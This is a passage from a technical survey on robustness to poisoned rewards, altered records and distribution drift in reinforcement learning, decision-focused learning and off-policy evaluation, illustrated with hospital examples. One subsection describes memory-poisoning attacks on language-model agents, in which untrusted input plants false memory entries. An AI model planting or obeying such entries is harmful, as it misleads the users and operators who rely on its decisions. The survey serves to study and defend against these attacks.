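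Suppose the best of several actions earns 0.8 on average and the next best 0.6. If an attacker subtracts 1 from the recorded reward in 40 percent of the steps that use the best action, that action's recorded average falls to 0.4. A learner that relies on the recorded averages then switches to the second-best action and loses an average of 0.2 per step, or up to 100 over 500 steps.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, train the DPT to resist such attacks. They start from an ordinary DPT and 200 sample tasks, and give each task its own attacker. Each round of training then has four steps:

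1. The DPT plays every task from an empty history. At each step there is a fixed probability ε that it sees the attacker's version of the reward instead of the true one.
2. The procedure keeps two logs, one with the rewards that the DPT saw and one with the true rewards.
3. Each attacker learns from the true rewards how to make the DPT earn less, and pays a penalty if its alterations exceed a budget.
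4. The DPT learns to predict the truly best action from the altered log. An oracle that knows the task supplies the right answer.

The main test is a *bandit* with five actions, or arms. Each arm's average reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and single rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. An episode lasts 500 steps. ε is 0.4, so the attacker can alter about 40 percent of the rewards. The attacker adds a fixed amount for each arm to these rewards, and the five amounts form a vector of length at most 3. The table shows total regret per episode. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

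| Method | No attack | Attack aimed at the method | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Adversarially trained DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Bandit method with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Thompson sampling is a standard bandit method with no defense against altered rewards. The last method in the table discards the highest and lowest rewards of each arm before averaging, and Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned it for this test. The adversarially trained DPT has an advantage over both because it was trained on many tasks of the same kind. An arm's true rewards cluster around one value. If an attacker lowers 40 percent of them by 1, they form a second cluster, and a model trained on this pattern can learn to rely on the larger cluster. Small alterations are harder to detect but do less harm.

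Training helped even more when the arms shared information. In a second test, the rewards of ten arms all depended on the same two unknown numbers, so rewards from one arm helped expose false rewards from another. The plain DPT had a regret of 71.4 under its own attacker, while the trained version had a regret of 2.5.

The random attack draws its five amounts at random within the same budget. The trained DPT's regret was 38.7 under this attack and 24.2 under the learned attack designed for it, so 24.2 is not an upper limit on its regret within the budget. Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that if training reached an equilibrium, where neither side could improve, the resulting guarantee would extend to every attack within the budget. They do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium, and the random attack's result suggests that it did not.

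An *adaptive* attacker, which reads the true history so far and adjusts its alterations during the episode, was much more dangerous than a fixed one. The DPT trained against fixed attackers had a regret of 88.1 under adaptive attack, hardly better than the plain DPT's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but it raised regret against fixed attackers from 22.8 to 38.0. Regret without any attack also rose, from 13.8 to 21.3, though this difference is within the margin of error. A designer therefore has to guess which kind of attacker the system will meet before choosing how to train it.

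The trained version's weaker performance on clean data was clearer in a task with several states, where an agent searched a small grid for the better of two goals. Without an attack, the plain DPT earned 306.8 per episode and the trained version earned 267.4. Under attacks aimed at each model, the plain DPT fell to 143.5 and the trained version to 242.2.

The method also needs an oracle and simulated tasks. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the oracle's answers in the bandit test with the second-best arm, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2, and regret without an attack doubled to 25.9. A hospital does not know for certain which action was best on each past day, and it cannot simulate hundreds of realistic hospitals with attackers in them. The paper suggests using recorded trajectories with simulated attacks instead, but the recorded actions would still have to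 be nearly optimal.

### False memories in language-model agents

Agents built on language models also act on stored records. Many keep a memory of earlier sessions, add entries as they work, and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new task. A false entry can affect every later decision for which the agent retrieves it, so it lasts longer than a single wrong sensor reading. It is easier to remove than a poisoned training record, because the operator can delete it without retraining the model. But the agent may already have written other entries that rely on it.

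An attacker who can influence what an agent reads and saves does not need direct access to its memory. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identified four channels through which false entries can enter the memory. In their tests, agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit. Existing defenses against prompt injection, in which outside text contains hidden instructions, did not cover these attacks.

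*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defenses, and false memories pushed all of them toward the attacker's goal at a non-negligible rate. Memories that stored each text whole were the most vulnerable. Summarizing the entries weakened the false content somewhat, and splitting them into separate facts weakened it more. Attacks that spread their content over several harmless-looking entries often failed because they required the agent to retrieve all of those entries together.

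Success rates from such tests are hard to generalize to real use. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), one earlier attack planted its entries more than 95 percent of the time and changed the agent's behavior in over 70 percent of cases on most datasets, but largely under idealized conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that some attacks assume direct access to the memory or to the user's account. Another must store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory that removes duplicates would prevent. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a more recent benchmark, also uses sandboxed tasks and synthetic histories.

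Few defenses deal specifically with false memories. An agent that saves and retrieves less is harder to exploit, but it also benefits less from its memory. Filters for harmful text can miss a false entry because it can look like an ordinary correction, such as a note that some data have moved to another database. To catch such an entry, the agent would have to check it against a source the attacker does not control.

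## Planning for outcomes that differ from the records

A hospital with accurate records and a good forecast can still order the wrong number of beds, because demand can change after the last record. If a new variant of a virus keeps patients in bed longer, the old records are still accurate but no longer describe the patients who arrive. Cleaning the records does not help against this change, called label drift, so the hospital has to allow for it when it orders beds.

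### When allowing for drift changes the order

Suppose the forecast is 100 beds, and demand may turn out up to 10 higher or lower. A missing bed costs 4 and an unused one costs 1. If the hospital orders 100 beds and needs 110, it pays 40. An order of q beds, with q between 90 and 110, costs at most

max{4(110 − q), q − 90}

The first term falls as q rises and the second grows, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal, at q = 106. The hospital's cost is then at most 16. If a missing bed also cost 1, the two terms would be equal at q = 100, and the hospital would order exactly its forecast. With a drift of up to r, a shortage cost of u and a surplus cost of o, the best order is the forecast plus r(u − o)/(u + o). *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) uses a similar balancing rule for a seller choosing how much to stock.

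Ordering 106 beds can make sense even without considering the worst case. If every level of demand from 90 to 110 is equally likely, 106 gives the lowest average cost, because an extra bed is worth ordering as long as the chance of needing it is above 1 in 5.

The six extra beds cost 6 when demand stays at 100, because they stand empty. When demand reaches 106 or more, they save 24. If demand otherwise never exceeds 100, the larger order pays off on average when the probability of such a rise is above 20 percent.

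### A game against the worst drift

Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues, in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, treat drift as an opponent. The learner predicts ĉ, and the optimizer picks the action a(ĉ) that is best for that prediction. The opponent sees the action and shifts the true outcome c by the most harmful d of length at most r. The two robust training objectives are:

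Robust two-stage: minimize Σ ‖ĉᵢ − (cᵢ + dᵢ)‖²

Robust decision-focused: minimize Σ f(a(ĉᵢ), cᵢ + dᵢ)

This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits before the other moves. The sequence matters because a hospital that knew the drift in advance would order exactly the right number of beds and incur no loss. *Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the decision-focused version as zero-sum, since the learner's loss is the opponent's gain. The two-stage version is not zero-sum, because the learner maximizes accuracy while the opponent maximizes the cost of the decision.

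A problem is *r-defendable* at c if some other prediction leads to a lower worst-case cost than predicting c exactly. The bed problem is 10-defendable at 100, because a forecast of 106 lowers the worst-case cost from 40 to 16. The learner protects the hospital by biasing the forecast, so 106 would mislead staff who read it as an estimate of demand.

The main theorem is that a defendable problem must be asymmetric, meaning that the drifts of length r cannot all be equally harmful to the action chosen for the exact prediction. The argument assumes that moving a prediction straight away from the outcome never reduces the loss from the resulting action. Suppose every drift of length r led to the same loss M for the action chosen for the exact prediction. For any prediction ĉ other than the exact one, the opponent could shift the outcome by r in the direction opposite to ĉ. The exact prediction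 would then lie between ĉ and the shifted outcome, so the loss from the action for ĉ would be at least M, and ĉ would offer no better protection.

The published proof assumes instead that decision quality is quasiconvex in the outcome, meaning that an action does at least as well at one end of any range of outcomes as in the middle. The argument above doesn't need this assumption, which fails for the bed order because an order does best when demand equals it. The assumption also fails for the paper's own quadratic example.

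Asymmetry is necessary but not sufficient for worst-case planning to change a decision. For a driver who takes route A, the most harmful drift makes A r minutes slower, while drift that makes A faster does no harm, so the problem is asymmetric. But the opponent can also make route B r minutes slower. The worst case therefore adds r minutes to either choice, and A remains the better one.

Johnson-Yu and colleagues also bound the regret, which here means the worst-case cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the best action without drift. If a change of one unit in the outcome changes the cost by at most L, then

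Regret ≤ 2L‖ĉ − c‖ + Lr

This follows from replacing the outcome with the prediction ĉ in both costs, which changes the first cost by at most L(‖ĉ − c‖ + r) and the second by at most L‖ĉ − c‖. The chosen action is the best one under ĉ, so the remaining difference is never positive. In the bed example, L is 4. For a forecast of 100, the bound is 40, which equals the worst case. For a forecast of 106, the bound rises to 88, although the worst case falls to 16. The deliberate bias adds to the bound just as an error would, so the bound cannot help the hospital decide how far to hedge.

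The comparison between the two robust learners assumes a perfectly expressive model, which can fit the best prediction for each record without affecting any other. Under this assumption, robust decision-focused learning has the lowest possible worst-case regret, because that is what it minimizes. Johnson-Yu and colleagues argue that robust two-stage learning can do strictly worse because it would keep to the exact forecast. In the bed example, however, it would move away from that forecast. As long as the order is below 106, the most harmful demand is 110, so raising the forecast reduces the prediction error. Robust two-stage learning therefore ends up with an order just below 106, practically the same as that of robust decision-focused learning.

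### Tests with imperfect models

Like real models, the models in the experiments were not perfectly expressive. Johnson-Yu and colleagues compared ordinary and robust versions of both kinds of learning on four problems, with 30 random seeds each. In the main comparison, the robust learners trained with the same drift budget as the test used.

Two of the problems were ordering hospital beds, where shortages were penalized more heavily than surpluses, and picking the most useful of several resources. In both, decision-focused learning did better than two-stage learning, and ordinary decision-focused learning beat even robust two-stage learning. In the bed problem, ordinary decision-focused learning over-forecast demand even though it was trained without drift, probably to compensate for forecasting errors. This may explain its advantage, since spare beds help whether demand exceeds the forecast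 because of error or drift. Robust training improved the bed decisions further at the three largest drifts.

In the resource problem, robust training made results vary less between runs. As with picking one route, allowing for drift cannot change which single resource is best to pick. The advantage over two-stage learning probably has more to do with the model, which was a straight line fitted to a cubic relationship.

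Johnson-Yu and colleagues classed the other two problems as symmetric and expected robust training to make no difference. It made little difference in choosing websites to advertise on, but in the portfolio problem both robust learners did better than the ordinary ones. The researchers attribute this to imperfect models.

A simpler explanation is that the portfolio problem is not symmetric by the theorem's test, since a fall in the value of the chosen stocks hurts the investor while a rise helps. The worst drift of length r lowers the return by r‖a‖, where a lists the share of money in each stock, and spreading the money makes ‖a‖ smaller. With two stocks whose expected returns are 10 percent and zero, and the risk penalty from the experiment, the best plan puts 75 percent of the money in the first stock if nothing drifts. If returns may drift by a total length of 0.1, the best share falls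 to about 65 percent, so anticipating drift would help even with a perfect model.

Decision-focused learning can also be more fragile than training for accuracy when the permitted actions change. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) tested this by swapping the start and destination of a shortest-path problem after training. The existing decision-focused methods got much worse, apparently because they had learned which paths were best rather than the cost of each road. A model trained for accuracy held up best because its training had treated every road equally.

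### Training through a hedged decision

A designer can also put the protection into the optimizer and leave the forecast unbiased. Tan and colleagues do this with their quadratic penalty, (γ/2)‖a‖², and show that every plan it produces is also the best plan against cost drift up to some length. With γ = 2, the delivery firm's 75 percent share for route A is the best split against a drift of up to about 1.58 minutes.

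This split adds 0.25 minutes to the average trip, which is a lot given that it shortens the worst-case trip by only 0.08 minutes. The penalty does limit how far a prediction error can move the plan. The hedged action is the available action nearest to −ĉ/γ. Because the set of available actions is convex, replacing any two points with their nearest points in the set never moves them further apart. A prediction error of length e therefore moves the action by at most e/γ.

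Adding a hedge after training creates a mismatch, because the predictor was trained to work with an optimizer that the firm no longer uses. Tan and colleagues' *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* uses the hedged optimizer during training too and scores each prediction by the recorded cost of the hedged plan.

This training can undo the hedge. The recorded costs contain no drift, so the predictor can score better by exaggerating cost differences until the penalty hardly matters. Tan and colleagues train on a convex substitute for their loss. Under their conditions, the ideal predictor for the standard version of this substitute forecasts twice the expected cost. The delivery firm would then forecast 40 and 42 minutes instead of 20 and 21. With γ = 2, it would send every trip along A, as it would without a hedge.

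The experiments do not test drift either. One involved planning shipments over 100 links using 80 to 160 training records. The integrated method had the lowest decision loss with up to 140 records and roughly matched the best method at 160. It also matched or beat a hedge added after training, even though its cost predictions were less accurate. Its advantage grew with the number of links and with the mismatch between the linear model and the true costs. These results are good reasons to use it when data are scarce or the model is too simple, but they don't show that it protects against a change in costs after training.

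### Searching for damaging workloads

Preparing a system for drift requires training it on examples of what might change. *Distributionally robust* learning minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions within some distance of the records. (A later section applies related methods to contaminated training data.) The changes that most reduce accuracy may be the wrong ones to prepare for. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) illustrates this with an emergency room. Some patients have outcomes that are hard to predict but almost never need intensive treatment. An influx of them makes the predictions worse without making the decisions harder. An influx of patients with more predictable outcomes but very different needs can do more harm, because staff have to choose between them.

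The definition of distance also matters. With *Kullback–Leibler* (KL) divergence, the search can give recorded cases more or less weight but cannot invent new ones. With *Wasserstein* distance, it can move cases to new values, but the problem is often too hard to solve exactly, and the usual approximations can be overcautious. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, search with a *diffusion model* instead, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Their training repeats three steps:

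1. Adjust the diffusion model so that it generates records on which the current predictor leads to bad decisions, with a penalty if the model fits the real records too poorly.
2. Generate a set of such records.
3. Train the predictor on them to make better decisions.

The test case is a cloud operator that sets aside computing capacity for a language model. Too little capacity degrades the service, and too much wastes energy. All predictors were trained on 751 sequences of conversation workloads recorded on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023. The table shows regret as a percentage of the best possible result, and the Wasserstein distance between each test set and the training data.

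| Test workload | Distance | 3D-Learning | KL | Wasserstein | Ordinary decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations 2023 | 0.0001 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| Conversations 2024 | 0.0961 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Code 2023 | 0.1459 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Code 2024 | 0.1011 | 27.8 | 45.6 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| Code 2023 and code 2024 | 0.1565 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 68.3 |
| Code 2023 and conversations 2024 | 0.1357 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
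| Code 2024 and conversations 2024 | 0.0687 | 18.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 | 43.6 |

3D-Learning had the lowest regret on every test set. On two of them, the Wasserstein method did slightly worse than no protection. A test set's distance from the training data predicted regret poorly. The 2024 conversations were almost as far from the training data as the 2024 code, but 3D-Learning's regret on the conversations was a tenth of its regret on the code.

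3D-Learning cut regret from 13.0 to 5.2 percent in the first row, which is surprising because protection against drift should not help much when almost nothing has drifted. Adding noisy copies of the training records also cut regret there, to about 9.5 percent, so the ordinary predictor probably needed more varied data even without drift. More varied data may also explain some of the improvement in the other rows. Training for decisions instead of accuracy contributed less. It lowered 3D-Learning's regret by 6.1 percent on average and raised it slightly on three of the seven sets.

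The method took 4,900 seconds and 6.8 gigabytes of graphics memory to train, while ordinary decision-focused learning took about 2,100 seconds and less than 0.035 gigabytes. It is no slower once trained. The harder problem for an operator is choosing how far the generated records may depart from the real ones. If the limit is too tight, the generated records resemble the training data too closely to help, and if it is too loose, the predictor learns from workloads that never occur. Wen and colleagues chose the limit with the best average result over all their validation datasets, which an operator cannot do without examples of the coming drift.

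### Preparing for the wrong amount of drift

The hospital faces the same difficulty. If it plans for a drift of 20 beds, it orders 112 and pays 12 when nothing changes, twice what it would pay if it had planned for 10. If it plans for 10 and demand rises by 20, it pays 56, compared with 80 if it had not prepared and 32 if it had ordered 112.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this trade-off in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. Their upper bound on the extra loss under drift is the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the distance between the true distribution and the nearest one the planner prepared for, so it shrinks as the planner prepares for more distributions. The second is a penalty for caution, which grows as the planner prepares for more. The third covers sampling error and other effects that don't depend on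 how many distributions the planner prepares for.

Under *robust satisficing*, the planner sets an acceptable average cost and limits how fast the cost may rise as the drift grows. Planning for a fixed amount of drift works better when the planner knows the drift's size but not its direction, while robust satisficing can work better when the planner knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. In a simulated supply network with rising demand, robust satisficing had the lower total cost in that second situation as long as early orders were cheap. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed once the planner overestimated the drift.

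Experiments by Johnson-Yu and colleagues show a similar effect. When they trained with one drift budget and tested with another, robust decision-focused learning beat robust two-stage learning in most combinations. It did worse in some combinations where it was trained for drift that did not occur in testing.

Caution is easier to justify when a wrong action is impossible to carry out than when it is merely expensive. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example of a yes-or-no decision where "yes" is best in every training case but breaks a constraint in some of the shifted test cases. The robust policy may give up some value in training cases close to the limit, but it breaks the constraint much less often after the shift.

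If a decision stays in force for years, the planner can instead wait and change it when it no longer fits. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) introduces RADAR, a test for when to make that change. It infers the planner's priorities from the existing decision, uses half of the new data to find a better decision, and compares the two on the other half. In one experiment, the mix of products in demand changed without affecting the best use of shelf space. At the largest shift in the main results, a standard test for changes in the data raised an alarm in every run, while RADAR did so in 6 percent. When a shift of the same strength required a new allocation, RADAR detected it in 68 percent of runs.

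Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the police zones that Atlanta used from December 2011 to March 2019. The standard test raised an alarm at every check, while RADAR raised none until June 2016. The replacement zones reduced the imbalance in workload by 43 percent, so a better plan did exist by then. A hospital ordering beds for next week cannot wait for such evidence, but it could use a similar test to decide when to revise its ordering rule.

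## Altered records in the evaluation of policies

A hospital usually decides whether a new policy is better than the old one by scoring both on past records. If somebody has altered those records, the worse policy can get the higher score, and the hospital may adopt that policy even if it trained both on accurate data.

The hospital's transfer records show only how each patient fared at the partner hospital chosen, for example as a reward between 0 and 1. A new policy would often have chosen a different hospital. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records gathered under one policy to estimate how well another would do.

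### How the estimators work

*Importance sampling* gives each record a weight, the probability that the new policy π takes the recorded action divided by the probability that the old policy π₀ took it:

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are right and the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. Changing a reward by d moves the estimate by wᵢd/n, so changes to records of actions that the old policy rarely took move it most. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that with limited data, the old policy's probabilities strongly affect the estimate's bias and variance.

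Importance sampling multiplies the weights of all the steps in a sequence. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting variance as exponential. Per-decision importance sampling reduces this variance by multiplying each reward by only the weights of the steps up to that point.

*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. The result is a weighted average of the recorded rewards, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them.

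*Fitted value methods* do not use these weights. They learn to predict the reward, or the long-run value Q(s, a), and average the predictions for the actions that the new policy would take. A false reward then spreads to earlier states through Bellman backups. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) prove that an adversary who controls any fixed share of the rewards, however small, can make temporal-difference learning, a common method of this kind, converge to any value function the model can represent. For example, if the true reward is always 0.5 and the adversary controls one reward in a thousand, recording 500.5 each time doubles the average to 1. A range check would catch that, but it would not catch smaller changes to more records.

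*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two approaches:

Estimate = (1/n) Σ [v̂(xᵢ) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Here q̂ is the predicted reward of the recorded action and v̂ is the predicted reward under the new policy. The name means that, given enough data, the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. It does not mean that the estimator resists altered records, because a false reward can enter through both q̂ and the weighted correction.

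### One record with a weight of 50

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 transfer records, and importance sampling on them estimates policy A at 0.62 and policy B at 0.60. One record shows a transfer to a partner that the old policy chose 2 percent of the time for such patients. The record has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 under B, which would always choose that partner, and 0 under A, which never would.

If somebody raises the reward in that record from 0 to 1, B's estimate rises by 50/1,000 to 0.65, while A's stays at 0.62. The hospital then adopts B and loses 0.02 in reward per transfer, assuming the original estimates were right. Raising the reward by slightly more than 0.4 would have been enough to make the hospital choose B. The weights average about 1, so changing a typical record's reward from 0 to 1 would have moved B's estimate by 0.001.

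With weighted importance sampling, B's estimate still rises by about 0.05 because the weights add up to about 1,000. A doubly robust estimate also rises by 0.05 if the hospital fitted its predictions to other records.

Weighted importance sampling does help when somebody alters the recorded probability. Suppose the record already shows a reward of 1 and B's estimate is 0.60. Changing the probability from 2 to 0.2 percent raises the weight to 500. Plain importance sampling then gives 1.05, which is more than any transfer can earn. The weighted version gives 1,050/1,450, or 0.72, which still puts B ahead of A.

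### An attack on five estimators

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, made the first broad study of such attacks. Their attacker leaves the policy alone and tries to distort its estimated value V̂. His problem has two levels:

Attack: choose changes zᵢ, each of size at most ρ, to at most a share α of the transitions, to maximize V̂(θ̂, z)

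Estimation: θ̂ minimizes the estimator's training loss on the altered transitions

θ̂ describes the value function in a fitted value method and the old policy's action probabilities in importance sampling. The evaluator often has to estimate these probabilities from the same records.

To avoid trying every set of transitions, Lobo and colleagues approximate the change in V̂ by Σ Iᵢᵀzᵢ, where

Iᵢ = ∂V̂/∂zᵢ + (∂V̂/∂θ)(dθ̂/dzᵢ)

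An influence function gives the last factor. The attacker picks the transitions with the largest Iᵢ and moves each one in the most harmful direction, as far as the budget allows. He then recomputes the estimate and takes a smaller step if it has not moved as intended. The true worst case is at least as bad as the one this search finds.

The researchers tested the attack on five simulated tasks, two of them medical. One medical task simulates tumor growth with or without chemotherapy, and the other HIV patients who can receive four treatments. The table shows how far the attack moved each estimate, as a percentage of its original value. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

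| Task | Fitted values | Per-decision | Weighted | Weighted per-decision | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 9.0–10.7 | 0.7 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 1.4–2.4 | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Grid | 95–98 | 97–98 | 0 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Pole balancing | 0 | 4–41 billion | under 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car on a hill | under 0.1 | 98–100 | 100 | 47–99 | under 0.1 |

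The paper labels these results α = 1.0, which would let the attacker change every transition, but elsewhere it reports similar errors for the HIV and car tasks after changes to 3 to 5 percent of the states. Each change could be up to half the typical distance between two states in the data, which is large for a single record.

No estimator withstood the attack in every task. The two weighted forms of importance sampling barely changed in four tasks but failed in the car task, where fitted values and the doubly robust estimator remained reliable. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalizing the weights reduces the influence of any single record. The test also favored the weighted estimators because the attack changed only the states. The rewards stayed accurate, and a weighted average of them cannot fall outside their range. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of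 false rewards, like the one in the hospital example.

Some estimators were more fragile when the old policy was more random. When the share of random actions in the HIV task rose from 5 to 25 percent, the doubly robust estimator's error rose from 118 to 1,489 percent. Random changes to the states had little effect. In the two medical tasks, harmful changes to randomly chosen records did almost as much damage as the full attack, so the direction of the changes mattered more than the choice of records.

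Standard outlier detectors were of limited use. One flagged every altered record in the cancer task, but also 26 percent of the accurate ones. With 5 percent of the records altered, only about one in six flagged records had actually been altered. Another detected at most 8 percent of the records that had been altered to mislead the doubly robust estimator.

These errors concern the estimated value of one policy, but the hospital chooses by comparing the estimates for two. An attack that shifts one estimate by a few percent can reverse the choice, even though an attack that doubles both leaves it unchanged.

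### Estimators that limit large values

Later work limits how much a single large value can move the estimate. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the average of the weighted rewards with

Estimate = (1/λ) log[(1/n) Σ exp(λwᵢrᵢ)], with λ < 0

When a weighted reward is very large, its exponential is almost zero, so increasing the reward further barely changes the estimate. With λ = −0.1, the false reward in the hospital example raises B's estimate by about 0.01 instead of 0.05, and even an infinite reward would not raise it much more. The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If somebody recorded −1 in place of 0, the estimate would fall by about 1.4, so the hospital would have to reject negative entries before using the method.

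The method's estimates are biased downward. In a test with 1,000 draws from a distribution with occasional huge values and a true mean of 1, its average squared error was 0.06, against 1.02 for the plain average. But it underestimated the mean by 0.16, and more data did not reduce this bias as long as λ stayed fixed. The bias tends to be greatest for policies that differ most from the old one, because their weights vary most.

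*Median-of-means* splits the records into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so a few bad records can spoil only a few groups. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) brought the method to off-policy evaluation to handle extreme but genuine rewards. Maity and Mitra use it against an adversary who controls each reward with probability ε. The error in the estimated values then settles at a level proportional to √ε, however extreme the false rewards are. They prove that no method can do better in general, except by a constant factor, so more data of the same kind cannot remove the error. Their analysis covers only false rewards and assumes that the records come from the policy being evaluated.

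Both methods can discard good evidence along with bad. When the hospital has only one record of the partner that B prefers for certain patients, that record deserves a large weight if it is accurate. An estimator that reduces that weight is safer against tampering but uses less information about what B would do.

### Three ways to test robustness

Most studies corrupt the training data and score the resulting policy on clean data or in a simulator. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) used this method to test a version of IQL designed for corrupted data. That version's average score under random corruption was 37.6 percent higher than ordinary IQL's, while two other learners lost more than 60 percent of their clean scores. Plain imitation lost the smallest percentage of its clean score, but a small loss does not by itself show that a policy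 performs well.

This design shows how much altered records harm learning, but the percentage of corruption can be misleading. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) includes a test that corrupts states, actions, rewards and next states in turn, drawing a new random sample of transitions each time. If each sample contains 30 percent of the dataset's transitions, only about 24 percent of the dataset remains intact.

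Other studies keep the trained model fixed, corrupt its inputs at decision time and score its decisions by the true reward. Farhat's tests of decision-focused models used this design, as did the tests of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, where the corrupted inputs were rewards. The design isolates the effect of corrupted inputs on a soundly trained model's decisions, but it cannot show whether the model would still have performed well if its training data had been poisoned.

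A tester can also corrupt the outcomes used for scoring, as in the hospital example. The policy and its actions stay the same, so any change in the score is an evaluation error. The test shows whether an organization would notice a bad policy or reject a good one, but not how well either policy performs with false records. A hospital that uses the same records to train, decide and score needs all three tests, and the first two require true outcomes, which it may not have.

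### Choosing settings with altered records

Developers also use held-out records to choose a model's settings, a step called *validation*. Suppose route A always takes 20 minutes, but a fifth of the delivery firm's records show 30, in both the training and validation data. An average forecasts 22 minutes and a median forecasts 20. On the validation records, the average has the lower mean squared error:

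Average: 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16

Median: 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 10² = 20

The firm keeps the average and sends its drivers along route B, which takes 21 minutes. On clean records, the average would have had an error of 4 and the median an error of 0, so the firm would have chosen the median.

Ordinary cross-validation puts bad records into every split, including those used for validation. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) instead used a small trusted set to choose the strength of *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 records, up to 35 percent of them poisoned, and kept 500 or 1,000 trusted records for validation. As the poisoning increased, the chosen penalty became stronger and the error rose only moderately. A penalty tuned on clean data left the model about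 as vulnerable as no penalty. A strong fixed penalty protected the model but made it less accurate when there was no attack. A larger trusted set did not always help, because the simulated attacker could see it too.

Trusted data are often unavailable. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) observes that a noisy validation set is typically the only option, since a clean one takes manual labeling. Whether it picks the right model depends on the errors. If 40 percent of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely whatever the image, a model with true accuracy A has an expected measured accuracy of

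0.6A + (0.4/9)(1 − A)

This rises with A, so with enough records the better model still scores higher. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives theoretical support for using even a small noisy validation set.

Label errors that depend on the image can reverse the ranking of models. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared two image classifiers with such errors in 40 percent of the labels. On the noisy validation labels, the first scored 46.5 percent and the second 45.9. On clean labels, they scored 65.8 and 69.9 percent, so validation picked the worse model. The first had probably learned more of the labeling mistakes, which raised its score on the noisy labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) measures the accuracy lost by selecting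 on noisy labels. It compares the clean accuracy of the version that noisy validation picks with that of the best version available.

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy's score often comes from a model. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops, and chooses their settings by the average value each policy's own value model predicts. If false rewards inflate those predictions, a policy that exploits those rewards also scores higher. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that confidence intervals usually depend on modeling assumptions and do not reliably show when an estimate has failed. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses how some researchers avoid the problem by tuning in the simulator without reporting it. Their results may then look better than a user with only historical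 records could achieve.

Sometimes no validation method can help. Suppose a hospital's file records 75 successes in 100 transfers to one partner and 450 in 900 to another. The first partner may really be better, or somebody may have changed 50 failures there into successes, in which case its true rate is 25 percent. The file looks the same either way, and so does any random split of it. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses an example of this kind to prove that, without full coverage, a learner that isn't told whether the data are corrupted cannot both approach the best result on clean data and withstand corruption. The hospital could settle the question by sending more patients to the first partner and recording the results reliably.

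### Accuracy can miss the worst shift

Even with true outcomes, a test can measure the wrong kind of error. Suppose a job program for unemployed people has ten places in each of two towns of 100 people, and a model predicts who is unemployed. In the first town, 80 people are unemployed, and the model correctly identifies 40 of them and all 20 employed people. Its accuracy is only 60 percent, but the program can use its predictions to fill all ten places with unemployed people. In the second town, only ten people are unemployed, and the model classifies all of them as employed and ten employed people as unemployed. Its accuracy is 80 percent, but all ten places go to people who already have jobs.

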